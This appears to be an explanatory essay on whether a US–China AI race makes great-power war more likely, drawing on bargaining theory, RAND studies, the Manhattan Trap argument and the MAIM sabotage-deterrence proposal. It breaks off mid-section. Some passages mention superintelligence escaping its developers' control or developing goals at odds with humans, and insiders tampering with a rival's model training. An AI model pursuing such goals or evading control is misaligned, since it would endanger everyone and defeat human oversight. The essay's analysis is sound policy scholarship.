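# Whether an AI race makes war between states more likely, and how to count that risk against the benefits of faster AI

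## The humanitarian case for faster AI and where war enters it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a business and, increasingly, a field of rivalry between states. The two leading countries, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. Scholars of international relations have studied for some years how particular military uses of AI might affect the chance of war. More recently, a smaller group of researchers has studied what could happen if AI quickly became as capable as people in all areas, or much more capable. Their findings bear on a separate dispute about how fast AI should advance. People who want it sooner often argue that speed saves lives. If speed also makes a war between great powers more likely, the same calculation should include the people such a war would kill.

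Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence means AI far better than people at nearly all of them. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that superintelligence might be as far above humans as humans are above fieldmice. Nobody knows how long it would take to get from AGI to superintelligence. The change could be slow enough for societies to adapt, or it could be drastically faster if AI systems took over designing better AI systems, which researchers call an intelligence explosion. Compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI, is mostly in data centers, large buildings that are hard to hide.

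### The cost of waiting

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, starts from what happens if superintelligence never comes. About 170,000 people die every day of disease, aging and other causes, or some 62 million a year. Superintelligence could, Bostrom thinks, find cures for all diseases and therapies that reverse aging, so each year without it is a year of deaths that might not have happened. Other writers have compared building AGI to Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers to compare it to bypass surgery for a patient with severe heart disease. The operation might kill the patient, but the disease will do so anyway, and waiting adds a little risk every day. (Bostrom's models, for many settings, favor moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment.)

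The 62 million deaths in a year are close to the upper limit on the lives a year's delay could lose, because only deaths that earlier AI would prevent count. Many people die of treatable infections in places with no clinic, and an AI that excels at biology would do little for them until somebody builds a clinic. New drugs also need trials and factories. Rendall and colleagues note the sceptics' point that even the best idea has to get through procurement and production before it changes anything. As an illustration, if bringing AI forward by a year averted a tenth of one year's deaths, it would save about 6.2 million lives, and if it averted a hundredth, it would save 620,000. Either figure would justify accepting a good deal of risk, though the larger would justify more, and we can't tell from the daily death count which is more realistic.

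Peace might be among the benefits too. Bostrom expects an aligned superintelligence, meaning one whose aims fit those of humans, to help coordinate efforts to avoid war. Rendall and colleagues, who are much more worried about an AI race, grant that AGI could help states monitor arms control agreements, misread each other less often and make binding promises. Economic growth might also ease tensions. Most of these gains depend on advanced AI already existing and working as intended, but some of the dangers come earlier, while governments are still guessing who will have it first.

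### Four routes to war

The most direct route from an AI race to war is an attack on a rival's AI program. An attack is preventive if it is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, and pre-emptive if the attacker believes the rival is about to strike. Many writers on AI use "pre-emptive" for both, but bombing a data center because it might produce superintelligence next year is preventive. The attacker would fear that its rival could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others.

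Nuclear weapons are a strong reason to doubt that a state could gain such a lead. A state with second-strike capability can respond to a nuclear attack with devastating nuclear retaliation, even if its enemy has better AI. Some analysts worry that advanced AI could locate the submarines and mobile launchers needed to retaliate, or build a missile defense that blocks the retaliation. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon for the opposite view, that countermeasures could thwart such attempts and even superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. A government that mistakenly feared losing its ability to retaliate could still be quick to attack in a crisis.

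Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a state would attack a rival's AI program. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might fail to destroy the program, and it is hard to imagine Washington or Beijing going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless from outside. But they also note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a state would be most likely to take that risk again if a rival's AI were plainly undergoing an intelligence explosion. The idea already appears in advice to policymakers. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommends that the US government run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI.

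A state might instead sabotage a rival by hacking its data centers, hoping that the damage stays below the threshold of war. It is unclear whether cyberattacks would work, and if they failed, the saboteur would have to decide whether to try something more violent. The victim might retaliate. It might also fail to notice the attack, and Rendall and colleagues point out that a state could then enter a confrontation overrating its chances because it didn't know an enemy had compromised its systems.

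China claims Taiwan as its territory. A single Taiwanese foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs, produces most of the chips inside AI data centers, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The more AI counts toward national power, the more it matters who can use those factories. Rendall and colleagues think a race would raise the odds of a crisis in the Taiwan Strait escalating into war. This could happen even if neither side believed in superintelligence, because wanting the chips would be enough.

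The remaining route to war is error. States that fear falling behind may put AI into their armed forces before they understand its faults, and automation leaves commanders less time to think. Nuclear launch decisions are the extreme case. Several governments have given assurances that humans will stay in charge of them, but the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating a launch, and Rendall and colleagues suspect that weaker states that are losing ground would be tempted to do the same. Adversaries can also manipulate today's AI systems. Rendall and colleagues concede that AI might make more rational decisions than frightened people would.

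AI capability is hard to measure, which affects all four routes. Intelligence services can count aircraft and missiles, but existing tests of AI capability are imprecise, so two governments can look at the same balance of power and each conclude that it would win.

### Fast progress, a race and a widening lead

Arguments about AI and war often conflate three things that can each happen without the others. Acceleration means reaching a given level of AI capability sooner, whoever does it and whether or not anyone is competing. An AI race is a competition in which states speed up because they fear a rival will get there first. Pulling ahead means that one state's lead over the others grows.

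Faster AI progress, a race between states, and a widening gap between them can each occur without the others. A better training method that everyone can read about moves the whole field forward and leaves the gap unchanged. Two governments can race hard and make little progress if chips or electricity run short. A state can also pull ahead by slowing the other side down, for instance by refusing to sell it advanced chips, even if its own progress is no faster than before.

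Racing, a large lead and faster progress are different things, so evidence about one is weak evidence about another. The case for expecting preventive attacks is mainly about the lead, because the attacker fears that a rival will get too far ahead. The case about badly tested military AI is mainly about racing, because the fear of losing makes people cut corners. The humanitarian argument is only about faster progress. A cancer drug that arrives two years early saves the same patients whichever country invents it, and whether or not anyone was competing. Showing that races or large leads are dangerous is therefore not enough to show that faster AI raises the risk of war. One also has to show that speed itself causes them or makes them worse.

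Faster AI progress can widen the leader's advantage in capability even if the follower stays the same number of months behind and no one's ranking or intentions change. Suppose the follower always trails by seven months. If capability, on some agreed scale, doubles once a year, the leader's systems are about one and a half times as capable as the follower's. If it doubles every three months, they are five times as capable.

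Policies also change the three in different combinations. If the United States slowed down alone, the frontier would advance more slowly and the gap would probably narrow. If both countries slowed by the same proportion, each level of capability would come later, but there is no obvious reason why either would gain on the other. Both scenarios count as "slower AI", but they could carry different risks of war.

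CNAS argues that a state with AGI would gain power only if it could turn the technology into wealth, weapons or influence at a tolerable cost, which might sometimes prove unworkable. The think tank distinguishes four phases, each with different temptations: both states are pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp of it, one has it, and both have it. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a Perry World House volume commissioned with the RAND research institute, considers whether the greatest danger lies in the ambiguous period before AGI or in the fast, competitive race itself.

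### The United States and China in late 2026

The United States has a small lead in AI models. According to the research group Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. CAISI (2026), a testing center in the US government, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April. The US lead in compute is larger. In May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance and China had 15 percent, according to Epoch AI. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) lists electricity, refined minerals, robots and cheap models that people actually use among China's advantages.

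American officials and executives speak openly of an AI race. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) collects examples, including a congressional commission's call in 2024 for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI and a White House plan with "Winning the Race" in its title. The US government's actions have been less consistent than this talk, since it has also loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China.

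It is harder to say whether China is racing to AGI. Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that AGI is not Chinese policymakers' goal. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese companies as competing mainly on other things, such as efficiency and adoption, with the heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba as exceptions. The title of The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) makes a stronger claim. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a similar claim that the race is mostly among American companies, and that some of the people who warn of a Chinese victory stand to profit from the warning.

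The opposing case, that China is pursuing AGI, has gained ground. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* describes frontier breakthroughs and wide adoption as parts of one policy, and finds targets linked to AGI in the government's "AI+" plan of August 2025. In *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), a set of interviews with specialists, however, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment reads the same plan as a program for using AI across many industries. Martin Chorzempa, also interviewed, observes that the AI companies DeepSeek and Moonshot both name AGI as their goal. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese developers are trying to close the gap on systems that improve themselves. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) adds that Chinese support for AI in robots and drones is partly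 an attempt to reach AGI by a different path, so China may be pursuing AGI even if it shows little interest in Silicon Valley's methods.

Spending figures don't settle whether China is racing to build AGI. Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu, combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). But a country short of advanced chips would show such a gap whether or not it was racing. It is probably the case that some leading Chinese labs want AGI and that the government has not made it the center of its strategy. CNAS largely agrees, but adds that AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities.

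The risk of war may depend less on what Beijing is trying to build than on what it believes Washington is about to have. Even a government that cared only about factories and political control could fear an American intelligence explosion if it believed one could happen. Beijing may be starting to believe this. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that in an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The *Qiushi* article did not call for slowing down, and jacquesthibs (2026) cautions in *Trump on superintelligence*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, that some may take the article as the journal's own opinion.

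## Theory: how a fast shift in power can lead to war

A government that believed its rival was about to build superintelligence could, instead of attacking or giving in, ask for concessions in return for leaving the rival's data centers alone. The rival would have good reason to agree, so fear of a rival's growth doesn't explain a war by itself. Fearon (1995) made a general version of this point in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, and much of the later mathematical work on war builds on it.

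### Why states fight when they could bargain

War destroys lives and wealth, so both sides would have done better to agree at the start on whatever settlement the war ends in. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 1. One of them has a 60 percent chance of winning a war, and the war would destroy a fifth of the territory's value. Fighting is then worth 0.48 to the stronger state and 0.32 to the weaker one. Any peaceful split that gives the stronger state between 0.48 and 0.68 leaves both better off than war would. The puzzle is why states sometimes fight when such splits are available.

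Some familiar explanations of war don't explain why states fight when they could settle. The lack of a world government leaves states free to fight, but it doesn't prevent them from settling. A leader may expect the gains from a war to outweigh the losses, but a settlement on the same terms would be better still because it avoids those losses. The common argument that a declining state should attack while it still can is also incomplete, as Fearon points out. The rising state doesn't want to be attacked while it is weak, so it could offer concessions, now and later, to prevent a war.

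Fearon thinks private information is one good explanation for war. Governments know things about their own strength and resolve that others don't, and they have reasons to lie, because a state that looks strong gets better terms. Each side therefore discounts what the other tells it, and may refuse a demand it would have met if it had known the truth. Governments can hide a lot about their AI. Satellites can show how big a data center is, but not which algorithms run in it or how well they work. A state might exaggerate its progress to win concessions, or conceal it to avoid an attack.

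Better information would not always keep the peace, though. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives the example of Britain in the 1930s. The British government didn't know how much Hitler wanted, and it made larger and larger concessions in the hope of satisfying him. It became readier to fight as it learned that he wanted more than it would accept. Inspectors might likewise make a state readier to fight if they confirmed that a rival was months away from an intelligence explosion.

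Fearon's other main answer is the commitment problem: a state that is growing stronger cannot bind itself not to use its future strength. It may sincerely promise to share its gains, but its rival knows that it will later be strong enough to refuse. Fearon argues that preventive wars between rational states come from this problem and not from uneven growth as such. If states could enforce each other's promises, one of them could grow as fast as it liked and give the other enough of the gains to keep it from attacking.

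First place in a race to superintelligence looks like a prize that states can't divide, such as a throne. Fearon doubted that indivisible prizes explain war, and Powell shows that the problem is again one of commitment. Two states could draw lots for such a prize, at odds that match their chances in a war, and both would avoid the losses of fighting. But the loser of the draw might not accept the result.

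### When concessions can't keep up

Powell worked out how fast power has to shift before bargaining fails. To keep the peace, a rising state has to make waiting at least as attractive to the declining state as fighting now. It can hand over benefits today and promise more later. But its promises are believable only if it will still want to keep them once it is stronger, and it will want to give less as its strength grows. War follows when the shift in power from one period to the next exceeds the bargaining surplus, which is what remains of the total benefits after subtracting what each side could secure by fighting.

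Suppose a prize is worth 1 a year for five years, and whoever wins a war keeps it for the remaining years. War does 0.2 of damage to the declining state. Its chance of winning is 50 percent now, so fighting now is worth half of 5, minus 0.2, or 2.3. If its chance falls to 10 percent within a year, fighting next year will be worth a tenth of 4, minus 0.2, or 0.2. It therefore loses 2.1 by waiting. Its rival can concede at most that year's whole prize, worth 1, which is too little to make up for the loss, so the declining state attacks.

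Now suppose its chance of winning falls by 10 points a year. It ends up at 10 percent as before, but takes four years to get there. Year by year, fighting would be worth this much to the declining state:

| Year | Chance of winning, sudden decline | Value of fighting | Chance of winning, slow decline | Value of fighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2.3 | 50% | 2.3 |
| 2 | 10% | 0.2 | 40% | 1.4 |
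| 3 | 10% | 0.1 | 30% | 0.7 |
| 4 | 10% | 0.0 | 20% | 0.2 |
| 5 | 10% | −0.1 | 10% | −0.1 |

In the slow decline, the declining state loses 0.9 by waiting out the first year, which its rival can make up for. It loses 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 by waiting out the next three years. The rival could keep the peace by conceding 0.9 in the first year, 0.7 in the second, 0.5 in the third, 0.2 in the fourth and nothing in the fifth, when fighting would leave the declining state worse off. The concessions add up to 2.3, the same amount the declining state could have expected from war at the start.

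A bargain is possible in the sudden decline too. If the rival gave up the whole prize this year and about a third of it in each of the next four, the declining state would again get 2.3. The rival would keep 2.7, more than the 2.3 it could expect from fighting if war also cost it 0.2. But by next year the declining state's threat to fight would be worth almost nothing, so the rival would have little reason to keep giving up so much. Even if the rival promised everything except what it could later take by force, its offer would total only 1.6.

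The speed that matters here is how fast the two states' relative strength changes. If both states advance together, their relative strength stays the same, however fast they go. If the chance of winning stayed at 50 percent, a state that waited a year would lose only 0.5, because a year of the prize would have gone by, and its rival could easily compensate it for that loss.

Faster AI could still matter because it can make a shift that was coming anyway happen in less time. In the example, both declines are 40 points. If AI drives the decline and AI progress becomes four times as fast, the peaceful decline becomes the one that leads to war. Faster progress can also make the shift larger by widening the leader's advantage in capability. However, nobody knows how a lead in AI capability would affect a state's chance of winning a war.

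The cost of war matters as well. Powell considers two patient states and a single shift in power, after which nothing changes. The declining state is sure to attack if

Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*,

where Δ is the fall in its chance of winning and *d* is the share of the prize that fighting destroys. A 40-point fall meets this condition if war would destroy less than about 29 percent of the prize, and a 10-point fall meets it if war would destroy less than about 9 percent. If war would destroy half the prize or more, no shift in power is large enough. A full nuclear war would surely be that destructive, unless the attacker could escape retaliation, which Fearon has more recently argued would be hard even with superintelligence, as Rendall and colleagues report. The model is therefore most worrying about attacks that leaders expect to stay small. It could also apply to leaders who think domination by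 a rival would be worse than anything they would lose in a war.

Powell writes that states may also fight because deterring an enemy forever can cost more than trying to eliminate the threat once. A state facing decades of heavy spending just to keep up in AI might reason this way. There may also be ways to make attack less attractive. *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (2021) applies the same bargaining theory to trade wars and concludes that a rising power can sometimes avert one by keeping up trade barriers, since these leave the winner less to gain. This reasoning applies better to a conflict over something the winner could use than to a strike that only destroys data centers.

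A breakthrough that nobody expects can't cause a preventive war, because the losing side finds out too late. But leaders don't have to be certain that power will shift. Suppose the declining state's leaders think their chance of winning will either fall to 10 percent next year or stay at 50 percent. In the example, attacking becomes the better choice once they think the fall is more than about 31 percent likely.

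Even then, war might not follow. *War Is in the Error Term*, a response to Fearon, argues that the conditions in bargaining theory are necessary for war but not sufficient. On this view, explaining why a particular crisis ended in war is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. We can use the theory to identify what should make an attack on an AI program more likely, but not to conclude that one will happen.

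### The case against racing to superintelligence

AI could produce an unusually severe commitment problem. States often keep their promises because they would lose trade, allies and trust by breaking them. A state with a decisive strategic advantage might not care about losing these, so its rivals could rely only on its goodwill.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use this reasoning to argue against an American race to superintelligence. They argue that people who favor racing have to assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that governments understand this and care most about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman don't defend these assumptions, but ask what would follow if they were true. A nuclear-armed rival would see an American project as a threat to its existence, and might attack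 data centers or chip factories before the project was finished. The rival would also want to avoid nuclear war, but might hope that a cyberattack, a conventional strike or even a small nuclear one would lead only to a limited war.

In their view, the United States could race without a serious risk of war only if its rivals didn't understand what superintelligence meant, didn't know about the project, or thought they could win the race. Rivals who didn't understand would not be racing, so the United States would have no need to race either. Hiding the project would be difficult because it would use enormous amounts of electricity and computing equipment, and even the original Manhattan Project leaked secrets to the Soviet Union. Rivals who expected to win would have to be close behind, which would leave the United States no time to make its systems safe. The American lead won't last if rivals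 can steal the project's results, but preventing theft would give them more reason to attack.

This argument is a good reply to anyone who wants to race because the winner would dominate the world, but it is weaker against someone who wants better AI for economic growth or ordinary military advantages. Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can seek a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence. But a rival might have trouble telling the two apart, especially when private companies openly say they want to build superhuman AI.

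Katzke and Futerman also dispute the idea that rational states are bound to race. They think superintelligence presents a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back as long as the other does too. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each state does better by racing whatever the other does. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is at least an 11 percent chance that its rival will. They therefore believe an agreement could work even if compliance checks were far from perfect.

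The conclusion depends heavily on the value of 2 assigned to racing alone. If racing alone were worth 9, a state would need to be 50 percent confident that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. If it were worth more than 10, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman set the value low because they think a state that raced alone would risk war, losing control of its AI, and a dangerous concentration of power at home. A leader who thought those problems were manageable would choose a higher number. Katzke and Futerman also argue that mistrust could start a race even when the danger is obvious. In their example, Washington sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, but a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. A government concerned only with national survival would then go ahead.

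They are optimistic about checking compliance because a superintelligence project would need huge data centers that look different from civilian ones. This seems to me the weakest part of the argument.

The companies that hope to reach superintelligence are building it from the same general-purpose models they sell to the public. Katzke and Futerman concede that control would be harder if better algorithms let developers rely on smaller data centers, or if developers could spread training over many sites. Shared dangers might still give states a reason to cooperate. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race as a series of games and reports that adding risks such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation to the model could create the conditions for cooperation.

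### What would make an attack more or less likely

*The Manhattan Trap* explains why a state might attack, but not how likely an attack is. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) assess that likelihood by applying four variables to three scenarios for a preventive war. They conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, as does RAND's later version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

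Their first variable is the shift in power that leaders expect. The odds of an attack are higher if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, and higher still if they expect the change to be fast and the first state's lead to last. Discussing the RAND paper in *Import AI 430*, Clark (2025) explains that the odds are lower if AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, because states that are behind may feel they have time to catch up. Spying could help them do so, and Rendall and colleagues mention analysts who think it would make any lead short-lived.

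A state also has more reason to attack if doing so would stop its decline, and less if the rival could soon rebuild. In the essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND researcher doubts that the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Destroying a few large data centers would be easier, but it would stop a rival only if the rival's program depended on them.

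Leaders also have to consider how an attack could harm their own country, including by starting a general war. The RAND analysis finds an attack more plausible if leaders think they can avoid such escalation. To make attacks more difficult and less useful, it suggests building spare data centers, spreading them out and hardening them. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also recommend making the AI industry more resilient, and their strategy does not involve restricting the pace of progress. If it worked, a country could reduce the risk of war without giving up the benefits of faster AI. However, bargaining theory suggests that a rival might attack before the work was finished if it knew the data centers would soon be much harder to destroy.

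Finally, leaders are more likely to attack a rival if they think conflict with it is inevitable. Conflict here includes the rival using its strength to make extreme demands without attacking. Leaders are more likely to attack if they believe the rival is committed to destroying them, and less likely if they expect to be able to live with it. Many states don't expect their much stronger neighbors to invade.

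An attack is most plausible when all four variables favor it, which helps explain why Burdette and Demelash think war is unlikely. They also find that a state is relatively more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one, although most discussion is about a laggard attacking the leader. A state that already had AGI would know what it was worth, and might have new weapons that made an attack easier. A laggard would have to guess at its value and attack with the weapons it has today. In bargaining theory, a state with a monopoly is also a declining state, because it will lose its advantage when others catch up.

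Other writers think the danger is greater. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, put Burdette and Demelash at the low end of the range of opinion and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) at the high end. Hendrycks and his coauthors propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a regime in which states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. Much of the disagreement is about what leaders will come to believe. Clark points out that telling policymakers how powerful AI could become might make war more likely. In the worked example, leaders who raised their estimate of the chance of a sudden decline from 20 to 40 percent would switch from accepting a bargain to attacking, even if nothing else changed.

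### Whether a leader could reassure its rivals

If war comes from promises that nobody can believe, a leading state might prevent it by making its promises more believable. Patell and Guest examine how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not threaten their survival even if AI made that possible. This strategy, which they call restraint, wouldn't require the United States to slow down or give up its lead. They answer the objection that restraint would be a concession to adversaries by arguing that avoiding a war with a major power is in America's own interest. They note that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability instead of for winning a nuclear war.

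Some of their proposals would be possible soon. American officials could give assurances in regular talks with other governments and make public pledges that would be embarrassing to break. AI developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that describe how an AI system should behave. The president could appoint officials with a record of restraint, and Congress could demand more say over first strikes, covert operations and secret weapons programs. Patell and Guest don't think any one of these would be enough, but hope that several together might be.

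Under their more speculative proposals, the United States would suffer a serious loss if it broke its word, or would be unable to break it. It could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, knowing that the host could seize or destroy them if it attacked a rival. This is a form of escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable until the owner has kept a promise. The United States could also build "active shields", weapons that can fire only in response to aggression. Or it could set up systems that automatically destroy or lock important American assets if they detect an American first strike. Patell and Guest admit that the government is very unlikely to accept anything like this today.

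Most signals of restraint are unconvincing because an aggressive state could send them too. Spending a lot of money to look peaceful proves little if the reward for avoiding an attack is a chance to dominate the world, and an aggressive state would gain more from being believed than a restrained one would. Penalties for breaking a promise work better in principle, because they affect what a state will want to do later. But they would have to be larger than the gains from domination. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries might no longer be able to. Even a large sum in escrow could look trivial after an AI-driven economic boom, and a state with overwhelming power might take it back.

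Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem, and add that a state's intentions can change as well as its strength. A new president might not share the old one's restraint, or the same president might find absolute power tempting. If AI refused to help with aggression, rivals wouldn't have to rely on anyone's intentions, but developers can't yet make AI refuse reliably. Rivals would also need to know that the United States had no secret system without the restriction, and that its AI wasn't producing dangerous weapons through ordinary research. Some reassurances could backfire. New rules for AI-designed weapons, for example, might lead rivals to conclude that such weapons were coming.

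American promises of restraint are therefore least convincing when rivals are certain that the United States is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, which is also when they would be most afraid. Patell and Guest think real adversaries might doubt that such an advantage was possible, that the United States was close to it, or that the United States would use it against them. Rivals might also expect to catch up eventually, in which case American promises would only have to hold until then.

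In the worked example, doubt about the shift in power reduces how much the rival has to promise. If the declining state is certain that its chance of winning will fall to 10 percent, its rival has to make a binding promise worth 1.1 on top of everything else it can offer. If the declining state thinks there is a 40 percent chance of that fall, a promise to give it 0.35 if the fall happens is enough.

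Reassurance would probably work best if it began early, while rivals still had these doubts. But some of it can't begin yet. Chips with built-in limits on what AI systems can do might take several years to develop, according to work that Patell and Guest cite, and the tools for verifying claims about AI systems are still at an early stage. If AI progress is fast enough, rivals could become certain of an American advantage before the United States has a good way to reassure them.

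## Theory: deterring AI projects by threatening sabotage

A weaker state that doesn't trust the leading state's promises of restraint can try to stop it from gaining the power to break them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how great powers might keep a balance this way. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), each power threatens to sabotage any project that looks like a bid for AI dominance. If everyone expects such a bid to fail, nobody should make one. The name plays on mutual assured destruction (MAD), the stalemate between nuclear powers that can each retaliate after a nuclear first strike.

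### How the threat would work

The case for MAIM begins with two reasons for a lagging state to fear a rival's AI project. The rival might gain a decisive strategic advantage, which Hendrycks and colleagues compare to the conquistadors' advantage over the Aztecs, or it might lose control of its superintelligence and endanger everyone.

Proponents of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) worry most about an "intelligence recursion", meaning fully automated AI research that could set off an intelligence explosion. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a reply to MAIM's critics, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a recursion could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. They add that most leading AI companies are planning for a recursion.

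MAIM also depends on AI projects being easy to damage. Frontier AI takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers so large and hot that developers can't easily put them underground. Security at most AI companies is lax. The supply chains for the best chips are fragile enough that a powerful state could block them for months or years. A company could fix some of these weaknesses, but that would take time and money away from its work on AI.

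Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible attacks as a ladder. A state would start with espionage, to learn what its rival was building and where. It could then turn to covert sabotage, using an insider or a hacker to tamper with a model's training and make the model worse. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on a data center's cooling or power supply, and then bomb the data center. At the top of the ladder, it could threaten targets unrelated to AI.

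Much of this could happen without anyone planning a system of deterrence, since states already spy on each other and prepare cyberattacks. Hendrycks and his coauthors want to make it less dangerous by having governments explain in advance which acts would lead to which responses, so that nobody mistakes the sabotage of a training run for the start of a general war. They also want governments to build data centers far from cities, where an attack would kill few civilians. They recommend that governments get better at spying and sabotage, and learn to tell a threatening project from a data center that only runs consumer services. Later, they suggest, governments could let each other inspect their data centers, perhaps with AI doing some of the checking.

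States would also have to leave their AI projects open to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that rivals could see heavy protection as a drastic escalation. An unsigned defense of MAIM, posted below an essay by two of its critics, suggests states might even agree to keep their computing power in a few large sites when they no longer need to.

### Preventing instead of retaliating

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the comparison with nuclear weapons is misleading. They list seven features that make nuclear deterrence effective, including that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, the victim knows who launched it, and enough of the victim's weapons survive to strike back. They find most of the seven missing or doubtful in the case of AI.

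Hendrycks and Khoja answer that some of these features don't matter, because MAIM works differently. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas a state under MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds, much as the United States has tried to stop Iran's nuclear program. The saboteur doesn't wait to be attacked, so it doesn't need weapons that can survive a first strike. The victim also doesn't have to know who sabotaged its project, because the prospect of failure is discouraging whoever causes it.

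This answers two of the objections but raises a different problem. Under MAIM, a government has to act on a forecast of what a rival's AI will be able to do and how the rival will use it, whereas under MAD it can in principle wait until the enemy has attacked.

It is also unclear how much the prospect of sabotage would deter states. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), RAND strategists Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr point out that a state loses about as much by giving up its AI program as by having a rival destroy it, so it might as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja quote this passage.

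Suppose success would be worth 100 to a state and the project costs 20. If sabotage has a 50 percent chance of succeeding, the project is still worth 30 on average. The state should give up only if it thinks that chance is above 80 percent. If the saboteur could also inflict further harm worth 50 each time it succeeded, that threshold would fall to 53 percent. But further harm is punishment, which MAIM is meant to work without, and it is more likely to start a war than sabotage alone.

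Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a state that pressed on. If a rival reserved its worst threats for a recursion, the state might choose slower and safer methods. It would also have to divert money from research to protection. And if it refused inspections and hardened its data centers despite repeated warnings, others would learn that its intentions were hostile. These are good reasons to think that MAIM would slow a determined state, but weaker reasons to think it would stop one. If milder sabotage has failed and the rival concludes that the state is hostile, the rival is close to the situation it wanted to avoid.

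### Knowing when to act

A state has to find a dangerous AI project before it can sabotage it. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that this would be hard. Much of a rival's progress may come from new algorithms and model designs, which satellites can't see. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model it had built with much less money and equipment than American companies used, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. A faster breakthrough could be over before an intelligence agency understood it. Agencies would also have to watch many companies at once, including at least a dozen in the United States.

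Spying could cause its own problems. An agent who reports on a rival's methods can also steal them, and the rival can't easily tell which the agent came to do. If a rival caught a state hiding its progress to avoid sabotage, it might not trust anything that state said afterwards.

Arnold distinguishes two kinds of mistake. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake it for a push to superintelligence, and attack. Or it might overlook a new type of model and do nothing while China won. Trying harder to avoid one mistake makes the other more likely. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance in a given year that a rival is attempting a recursion, and that American intelligence would detect 90 percent of real attempts but raise a false alarm in 10 percent of the years without one. That accuracy would be remarkable by the standards of espionage, but only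 about a third of the alarms would be real, so a government that acted on them would attack the wrong target about twice as often as the right one.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information makes conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence. They expect MAIM to improve the information, because a state that wants to avoid sabotage has a reason to let others check its data centers. States rarely adopt intrusive inspections without a strong motive, and fear could be one. Arnold objects that better tools for checking don't exist yet and might come too late.

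Bad information would be a danger with or without MAIM, but the policy could change how governments respond to it. Today, an official who gets an ambiguous report can ask for more intelligence. If the government had spent years preparing sabotage and threatening to use it, the official would also have to worry that doing nothing would damage the government's credibility.

#### Vague red lines

Wildeford and Delaney raise what strategists call the salami-slicing problem. A state can advance its AI in many small steps, none alarming enough to justify an attack, whereas a nuclear launch has no intermediate stages.

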